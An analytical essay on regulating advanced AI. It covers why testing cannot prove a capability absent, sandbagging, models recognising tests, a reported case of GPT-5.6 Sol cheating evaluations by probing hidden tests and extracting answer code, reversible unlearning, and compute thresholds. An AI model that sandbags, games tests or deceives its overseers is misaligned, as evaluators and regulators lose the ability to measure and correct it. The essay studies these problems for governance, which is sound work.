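*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues including Russell and Yoshua Bengio, argues that this difficulty cannot be overcome for long-term planning agents, especially those trained by reinforcement learning to plan far ahead much better than people do. If such an agent aims to get as much reward as possible, and the people in charge will at some point withhold reward, it has a strong incentive to remove them from the process if it gets the chance, and to deceive them until then. An agent that understands this would behave well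 during a test, because misbehaving would get it switched off.

Cohen and colleagues therefore think testing is unlikely to uncover the danger. They propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and tightly control the resources for building them. Under this proposal, nobody could meet the burden of proof by testing.

Opponents of the proposal can object that long-running agents are now ordinary products, and that "sufficiently capable" brings back the measurement problem the proposal was supposed to avoid. The second objection identifies a real weakness. But part of the rule concerns the system's design, and an inspector can check the developer's plan and training code before the run starts to see whether it uses reinforcement learning on long tasks. The ban would then need a measure of capability only to exempt weaker agents.

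### How much a clean record proves

Testing can still support a weaker claim, that a model's chance of success is probably below some number. Suppose a model makes *n* independent attempts at a prohibited task and fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the probability of that clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this probability falls to 5%:

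$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials with no successes, the upper bound on the success rate is 1%. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would still record no successes in about one of every 20 such tests.

Someone who uses the model repeatedly can succeed even if each attempt has only a 1% chance. The table shows what an attacker could achieve with 1,000 attempts if the true rate equaled the bound.

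| Clean trials | Success rate the test cannot exclude | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Practically certain |
| 300 | 1% | Practically certain |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |

To get the attacker's chance below 5%, a developer would need nearly 60,000 trials without a success. That may be feasible if each trial takes a minute, but not if each is a simulated break-in that lasts two days.

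The burden depends heavily on the level the statute sets. If a law banned only models that succeed at least 80% of the time, two failures in a row would be enough by the same standard, because such a model would fail twice in a row at most 4% of the time. It is therefore fairly easy to show statistically that a model falls short of a high threshold. The statistics become a serious obstacle when a single success does the damage, as with intrusion or a biological weapon.

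The trials also have to be independent. If testers give a model ten attempts at each of 30 networks, and success depends almost entirely on the network, they have run something closer to 30 trials than 300, and the bound is about 10%. The bound also covers only the kinds of network tested, so a model's failure against bank networks is weak evidence that it would fail against hospital networks.

### When more trials don't help

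The bound describes how the model performs with the tester's prompts, tools and time limits. The model may perform far better in a different scaffold, as OpenAI found when it changed two settings on ARC-AGI-3. Running more trials in the weaker scaffold would make the bound more precise, but wouldn't show how the model performs in a stronger one.

Sandbagging has the same effect. Suppose testers start with a 10% suspicion that a model has the prohibited ability, and think that a model with the ability would have a 20% chance of hiding it in every trial. Before any testing, there is a 2% chance that the model is capable and hiding it and a 90% chance that it is incapable. A long clean record rules out nearly everything else, which leaves

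$$\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.90} \approx 0.022$$

or about a 2% chance that the model is capable. The figure stays there whether the testers run 300 trials or 3 million. They can lower it only with evidence about whether the model is hiding something.

Anthropic has worked through a hypothetical case in which developers cannot rule out either that a model is able to cause a catastrophe or that it is able to sandbag strategically or undermine monitoring. The developers may have reasons to doubt that the model is deceiving them, but they cannot make a simple case that it isn't.

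Testers can get past a model's reluctance by fine-tuning a copy on the prohibited task and rewarding success, which makes it much harder for the model to keep holding back. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing its open model gpt-oss. According to its paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a version trained to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking still did worse than the company's closed model o3. This is much better evidence that a capability is absent than a set of refusals. But if a statute bans developing the capability, the testers might commit the offence themselves by deliberately trying to create it, so the statute would need to exempt them.

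Some models also recognise when they are being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the conditions of an official emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI is to watch the model in real use, but waiting to see whether a model will attack a real power grid defeats the purpose of a ban.

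OpenAI now recommends that developers track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It also recommends that automated graders not see a model's written reasoning, because a model that loses marks for admitting something may learn to stop writing it down. These precautions are sensible, but they rely on the model continuing to write down when it suspects a test.

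### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. Sol cheated in more of these tests than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests used to mark its work. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts.

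| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The estimate is so uncertain because excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

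A court could not base a verdict on these measurements either. If a statute prohibited models with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would be legal by METR's standard method and illegal by the other two. The right way to score the cheating also depends on what the law forbids. A model that extracts hidden code from its test environment has shown some of the banned ability if that ability is breaking into computers, but has avoided the work if the banned ability is doing AI research.

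METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. A regulator might reasonably accept such evidence for a licence, but a defendant or a prosecutor would want to test it. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says their review did not change its conclusions or tone, but warns readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

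METR found some comfort in how openly Sol misbehaved, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehavior. METR also said it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. Sol already showed considerable awareness of its test environment. For models much more capable than Sol, METR's concern comes close to what Cohen and colleagues argued about planning agents in general.

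### Safety cases

A regulator who can't get proof that a capability is absent could ask for a safety case. This is a structured argument that combines the test results, the known weaknesses of the tests and the safeguards, so a reviewer can see which claims depend on which evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have used such arguments before.

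*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into four categories. The first is that its system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe, and only this argument would be a defence under a capability prohibition. The others are that control measures would stop the system, that it is trustworthy despite being able to do harm, and, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for it.

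Developers will probably also be unable to keep making that argument as systems become more dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that safety cases for current systems could rest on tests showing that the systems lack dangerous capabilities. For significantly more dangerous systems, it predicts that developers will argue that safeguards work or that the system will not use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe. It also describes the methodology as early-stage.

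OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes a rigorous case harder to write than one for an aircraft or nuclear plant.

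The procedure has some good features, which *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes in detail. The case covers training for good behaviour, containment and monitoring. A colleague outside the team that wrote the case looks for flaws in it, writes a dissent and estimates the risk separately, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If nobody answers an urgent alert in time during training, the run pauses automatically. If a discovery such as a security flaw undermines the case, the company should be ready to pause every run that relied on it.

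OpenAI employees hold all of those vetoes. The proposal gives auditors enough access to check the case but not the power to stop a run. A statute could move one veto to a government official without changing much else. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need separate arguments for the first large run and for deployment. Following the guidelines would do little to show that a model lacks a prohibited ability, because they mostly concern keeping a capable model contained, monitored and well behaved.

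The dissents, like registered forecasts, could show a jury what executives knew, so employees may soften their dissents. Congress could bar the documents from use in court if the developer had disclosed them to the regulator, though some guilty executives would benefit.

### Taking the capability out

A developer whose model fails a checkpoint might try to remove the ability instead of destroying the model, and the Sanders–Casar bill apparently allows for this. One method is to filter the training data so the model never learns the dangerous material. The other is unlearning, which changes a trained model's weights to remove that material.

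Unlearning takes little compute and can look very successful. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous topics. It brought the model's scores on questions about biological weapons and hacking close to guessing, with little loss of general knowledge. Later that year, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues recovered most of such a model's hazardous ability by fine-tuning it on as few as ten unrelated examples. The knowledge had evidently still been in the weights. If anyone can restore the ability this easily, the model surely "can easily be modified to exhibit" it, so unlearning would not have helped its developer under the sponsors' wording.

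Filtering the training data has a longer-lasting effect than unlearning. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than unlearned models usually withstand, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use the dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or a search tool supplied it. If a statute counts the scaffold as part of the system, a filtered model with a search engine may therefore still be illegal.

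These were also small models, and the banned ability was mostly knowledge of particular facts, which is not true of several of the bill's precursor traits. A developer can remove papers on enhancing viruses from the training data, but hacking and automating AI research both draw on ordinary programming. Filtering out everything that teaches these skills would leave a model that few customers would pay for. Deception is even harder to filter out, because novels, histories and newspapers are full of it. A capable model may also work out something its developer left out of the data, especially after reinforcement learning.

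Developers have to filter the training data before the large run, so filtering can't fix a model that fails a checkpoint unless the developer starts again. A compromise is to make the model unlearn the ability, then train a fresh model to imitate the altered one. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found that this makes the ability much harder to restore, but it takes well over half as much computing as training again from scratch.

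A regulator shouldn't accept a low score alone as proof that a capability has been removed. A better test would give a skilled outside team the weights, a budget and a deadline, and ask it to restore the capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists outside red teams and bug bounties among the ways to test safeguards, and a bounty would give the team a reason to try hard. The budget and deadline could match the statute's definition of easy modification. If the team fails, the developer has shown that the capability is hard to restore with that much effort and that year's methods. A later advance in fine-tuning would be a reason to repeat the test.

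## Capability bans combined with measurable triggers

Nobody can run tests like these on every AI model, so a regulator needs a cheap way to pick out the ones worth testing. Laws usually do this by the amount of computing used in training, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains. People who want the law to name capabilities instead argue roughly as follows:

1. The danger comes from what an AI system can do.
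2. The amount of computing used to train a system tells us less and less about what it can do.
3. When the available stand-in for a danger is poor, the law should name the danger itself.
4. So the law should name the capability.

A model's danger depends mostly on its capabilities. A model that can't break into computer systems isn't a hacking risk, however much its training cost. But the danger also depends on who has the model and how well its possible victims defend themselves. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, describes compute as a proxy for capabilities, and capabilities as a proxy for risk. It warns that rules built on several layers of proxies can easily stop serving their purpose. A statute that names the prohibited capability would not need compute as a proxy, but it would still use capability as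 a proxy for risk.

### Is compute becoming a worse guide?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to predict text at a given level of accuracy halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If a level of performance takes *C*<sub>0</sub> operations today, then *t* months from now it takes

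$$C(t) = C_0 \cdot 2^{-t/8}$$

On this estimate, an ability that requires 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would require 10<sup>25</sup> in about 27 months. That tenfold drop would take 17 months at one end of the range and 47 at the other. It would take 12 months on the tenfold-a-year estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list.

These averages may greatly overstate how fast small models have improved. Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the past gains came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, and that this change helps large models much more than small ones. If so, a low compute line would stay useful for longer than a high one.

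Distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, further weakens the link between training compute and capability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned an openly published model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger model R1. The smaller model then solved 72.6% of the problems from a hard American school maths competition. When DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on a model of the same size without R1's examples, that model solved 47%. A count of the smaller model's training compute would leave out the compute DeepSeek had used to train R1.

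R1 took little computing power to train by the standards of these laws. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the main training run took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is a third of the threshold for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, yet R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, one of the best models of the time, on several maths and programming tests.

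Developers can also improve a model's performance after training by letting it work for longer, which is known as inference scaling. OpenAI reported in 2024 that o1 solved 74% of problems from the same competition in a single attempt, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 answers. The training compute was the same in all three cases.

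Ranking models by training compute can misorder their capabilities, even within one company. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, because extra post-training on a smaller model gave better returns. A compute cap set between the two would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5, the more capable model. However, OpenAI doesn't publish these figures, and Epoch expected it to return to larger training runs for GPT-6.

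Compute is becoming a worse guide to capability, but that is not enough to support the argument. Compute is a poor way to rank two leading models, and a fixed threshold goes out of date within a few years. It still easily distinguishes a frontier model from a spam filter, and every model that has led the field since 2023 probably took more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train.

### What a compute figure is good for

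The main reply to the argument is that, before training, a developer knows how much compute a model will use but not what it will be able to do. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that compute is easy to calculate and that a cloud provider can confirm the figure without seeing a company's secrets. Compute also tracks cost, so a compute threshold tends to spare small developers. They accept that capability tests are a better guide to risk. But these tests come too late and are too hard to run to serve as a first filter.

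They conclude that regulators should use compute to choose which models to examine, and further tests to determine what the developer has to do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2024) similarly describes a compute threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. This removes much of the disagreement, because someone can believe that the law should forbid capabilities and still want regulators to use compute to choose which models to test.

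Some of the 2024 advice on measuring training compute is out of date. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, since fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest typical case they knew of. But in July 2025 the developer xAI said it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale". A law that counted only pretraining could miss half of the computing used to train such a model. The approach in a recital of the EU's AI Act is more sensible because it includes all computing used to improve the model before deployment.

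Aspen Digital reports the objection that developers may also build models to fall just below a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler answer that cutting compute generally produces a less capable model, so avoiding the rule also reduces the risk, though this argument was more convincing before R1. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine fine-tuning, distillation, the expansion of existing models and inference as possible ways around a threshold. They still think compute is useful because it can identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, though imperfectly.

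The obvious way to keep a numeric threshold from becoming obsolete is to update it. The Institute for Law & AI warns in its *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025), on a draft California report, that fixed numbers are especially likely to become obsolete. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission can amend its threshold itself to account for algorithmic and hardware efficiency, while California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

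It isn't obvious, however, whether to lower or raise the threshold. A regulator following the eight-month estimate would have to lower a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> to about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> after two years to keep covering the same ability. Each cut would cover more universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler point out that regulators might instead have good reason to raise the threshold if models near it turned out to be harmless or society became better at defending itself.

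### A model just under the line

Suppose a company with 80 employees trains a model called Larch, which has 100 billion parameters. Training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and post-training brings the total to 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. DeepSeek estimated the chip rental for R1's base model at $5.6 million, which suggests about $16 million for Larch. Some of the training data comes from a stronger model. After release, customers find that Larch can take an AI research project from idea to results with little help.

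The Sanders–Casar bill contains both kinds of trigger but doesn't connect them. The pause starts at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a figure the new department's secretary would adjust every year, so it would not apply to Larch. The ban on precursor traits probably would, since Larch can automate research. Larch's makers would therefore get no warning from the compute threshold, but could go to prison for violating the ban if they had been reckless. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that some violators could also be barred from the AI industry for ten years.

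Larch is only 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations below the 10<sup>25</sup> line. If the department counted fine-tuning, a customer who fine-tuned Larch with that many operations would bring it to the line. The pause forbids anyone to train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, so the customer would then have to stop work, while Larch's maker would still be free to improve the original model.

### A presumption that the developer can rebut

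Larch falls just below the 10<sup>25</sup> operations at which the EU's rebuttable presumption begins, but the European Commission could still bring it under the Act by designating it, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. The Commission considers factors such as benchmark results, the training data and the number of users.

California's legislators initially tried to cover models like Larch. The version of SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations *or* models that could "reasonably be expected" to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. But as far as outsiders could tell, nobody released a model that large in 2024, so there was nothing to compare Larch with. The final version dropped the performance clause and required both more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations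 *and* more than $100 million in training costs. Larch would fall far below both thresholds. *Legal Considerations* points out that the performance clause widened the definition, while the cost condition narrowed it.

A presumption works well for deciding who needs a licence or a test, since the developer can rebut it with evidence. It would be of little use in an American criminal trial. In *Leary v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court rejected a law that let juries presume that anyone caught with marijuana knew it had been smuggled into the country. The Court required substantial assurance that the presumed fact was more likely than not to follow from the proven one. Most models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations are clearly not superintelligent, so a presumption that they are would fail this standard.

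### General words and a list of tests

Congress could instead forbid a capability in general words and have the department list the tests that define it. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used a similar structure for reporting. It described dangerous models by their abilities, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, and told the Commerce Department to write the technical conditions. Until Commerce did so, companies were to use a placeholder threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finished its rule, so the placeholder was the only definition companies ever had. A capability ban could likewise go without its intended tests if the agency is slow to write them.

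The statute also has to give the department explicit authority. Under the major questions doctrine, courts want clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks that defining "frontier AI" could qualify. A list of tests that outlawed several companies' main products almost certainly would qualify. Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 avoids the problem because, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket, it requires Congress to approve any new definition the Energy Secretary proposes. Congressional approval gives the definition more legitimacy, but it would probably take so long that the tests would be out of date.

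In theory, this design deals with Larch best. If the list includes a test of AI research with a pass mark, Larch's makers can run it at every checkpoint and stop when the score gets too close to the mark. In practice, the department doesn't know that an 80-person company is training anything. Requiring registration well below the level of concern, say at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, would fix this. By the same arithmetic as before, a run of that size would cost less than $2 million, so the rule would cover some universities and start-ups. They could reasonably be asked to file a plan and run the listed tests, provided the tests were cheap.

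### Benchmark scores

A legislature could write a test and a score directly into the statute. The rule would be very clear when it passed, but the score might soon stop indicating the capability the legislature meant to prohibit. For example, GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions published in November 2023. Experts scored about 65% on questions in their own fields, and GPT-4 scored 39%. A legislator could reasonably have treated a score above the experts' as a sign of superhuman scientific ability. Within a year, OpenAI reported 78% for o1, which is useful but not generally considered a superhuman scientist. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose just as quickly in 2026.

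A benchmark on which the best models all get near-perfect scores is less of a problem for a ban than for research. Researchers need a test that can tell those models apart, but enforcing a ban only requires knowing whether a model is above the threshold, and a model with a perfect score clearly is. However, models have repeatedly passed tests long before they could do the jobs those tests were supposed to represent, so a threshold score set in statute would tend to ban models too early. Legislators would then come under pressure to raise the threshold, and might be less willing to enforce the next one.

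A developer can also aim for a low score. *Legal Considerations* cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. If the limit were 80% on a public research benchmark, Larch's makers could leave tasks of that type out of its training, score 76%, and sell a model that did real research just as well. Secret tests that the department replaced every year would make this harder, but they would also give the developer less of the clarity that made a benchmark attractive.

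### Rules on conduct and on companies

A conduct rule, such as a ban on letting an AI system train its successor without a named person's approval, applies to Larch whatever its compute or test scores. Its makers could sell it and a bank could use it, but a customer who left it to train its successor overnight without that approval would commit the offence. The prosecutor would have to prove what the customer did, not that Larch "greatly accelerates" anything.

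Reason objects that the Sanders–Casar bill seems to ban systems for what they could do rather than for the harm they have done. A conduct rule answers most of that objection because it punishes a person's act, and it still applies before any disaster. But violations are hard to detect. If Larch's weights are public, thousands of people can break the rule on rented machines, and they control the records that would prove it. The government would need cloud providers to keep records too.

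*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes rules that would apply to large developers based on a characteristic of the company, such as its total spending on AI research, rather than the properties of one model. An auditor can check spending, and a company can't get below the threshold by splitting a training run or moving computing from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The approach also suits recursive self-improvement, which depends on how a whole organisation works. SB 53 already uses a version of it by placing its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

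The drawback of this approach is that it would miss Larch, whose maker is far too small for any such rule, even though the same model would be covered if Anthropic had trained it. A defender could reply that small companies usually follow large ones by some months, so regulators would already have seen the ability in another company's model. That is a fair answer for most abilities, but a poor one if a single copy held by a careless person is enough to cause the harm.

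| Design | Does it cover Larch? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuttable presumption at 10<sup>25</sup> | Only if an official designates it | Somebody noticing the model |
| General ban with an agency's list of tests | Yes, if it passes a listed test | Registration below 10<sup>25</sup>, and tests that exist on time |
| Benchmark score in the statute | Perhaps, depending on how its makers train it | A test that still represents the ability |
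| Conduct rule | Yes, when someone uses it in the forbidden way | Records of who started which run |
| Company rule | No, because its maker is too small | Dangerous abilities appearing first at large companies |

A legislature could use several of these measures together. Larch's makers would have to register it at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the department would know it exists, and they could release it only if it passed the listed tests. The crimes would be failing to register, skipping the tests, releasing a model that had failed them, and leaving a model to train its successor unattended. A jury could decide each from records. A general-purpose company rule would add security and reporting duties for the largest laboratories, where a new ability is most likely to appear first.

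### The dispute over banning superintelligence at all

Even with better triggers, governments would still have to decide whether to ban superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement was signed by people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Obama. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, wrote in support of the Sanders–Casar bill that the present course will most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

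Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is one of the ban's most careful critics. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that he called the Statement counterproductive and silly. He explained why in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate with one of the Institute's founders. He thinks any statutory definition of superintelligence would probably ban a system that had solved the great open problems of mathematics, compressed decades of science into a few years, and surpassed every human lawyer and programmer. He expects something like it by about 2030 and doesn't think it would be inherently dangerous.

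This is a strong objection to the cognitive test in the Sanders–Casar bill, since such a system would probably meet that test. It is weaker against a ban on systems able to overthrow a government. Tegmark answered that the law needn't define superintelligence. Companies would have to show independent experts that the harms of a powerful system were acceptably small, as drug companies do.

He used the example of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, and said that regulators don't need a special rule against drugs that do that. He wrongly placed more than 100,000 victims in the United States. The US Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve the drug, and most of the roughly 10,000 victims worldwide were in other countries. The real history supports his argument, because an American official kept the drug off the market by asking for better evidence of safety, without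 needing to predict the particular harm.

Tegmark's scheme is close to Russell's, and Ball's objection that regulators don't usually ask anyone to prove a negative applies to both. An aeroplane maker instead shows that turbine blades and other parts meet technical standards, and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a general-purpose model. For now, Ball's argument is stronger. Tegmark's scheme would in effect ban whatever the experts were unsure about, though he might accept that.

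Ball also argues that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. A ban would then leave the work to one officially approved group, perhaps an international cartel, which could itself be dangerous. Supporters of a ban can reply that weaker models still offer plenty to study. That reply works better for the 2025 Statement, which would lift the prohibition once scientists agreed on how to control superintelligence, than for a permanent ban, which would give them no reason to agree.

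Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026) that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, while many of the worst risks remain speculative. Casar and Tegmark answer that useful tools would stay legal, and Tegmark cites AlphaFold, the protein-folding program. That is true of narrow tools, but a general model that could run a medical research programme could probably run an AI research programme too. The list of precursor traits would therefore forbid it, and the sponsors have to accept losing some of the benefits Castro describes.

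Castro's argument about speculation is weaker, because AI systems did break into other companies' computers in 2026, even if nobody has seen one threaten a government. In ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), he proposes incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems instead. Both are worth having with or without a ban, but monitoring incidents helps only if the first serious one is survivable. Ball concedes a version of this point, accepting that lawsuits can't deal with a catastrophe whose cost exceeds everything the company owns. He prefers controls at physical chokepoints, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Such screening would make biological weapons harder to build but would do little about a system that worked entirely through computers.

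Castro's last objection is that China would continue and take the lead, leaving the underlying risks in place. This is a strong argument against a ban in one country. The sponsors' answer is to seek international agreements at the same time, and the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, would put more emphasis on those agreements. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reports. He had earlier urged Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal.

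An international deal would have to rely on compute much more than a domestic law would. An American regulator can order an American company to hand over its weights for testing, but China and the United States are unlikely to let each other's inspectors test their best models. Inspectors from either side could count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use without learning what the models can do. ControlAI's British bill combines a ban on the capability with restrictions on inputs, which suits a single country that hopes others will join. MIRI, which wants a treaty from the start, relies on the compute cap. Its draft also restricts research into more efficient training, because a few years of algorithmic progress would otherwise make the cap useless. Inspectors would find that rule far harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because researchers can share a new training method by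 email.
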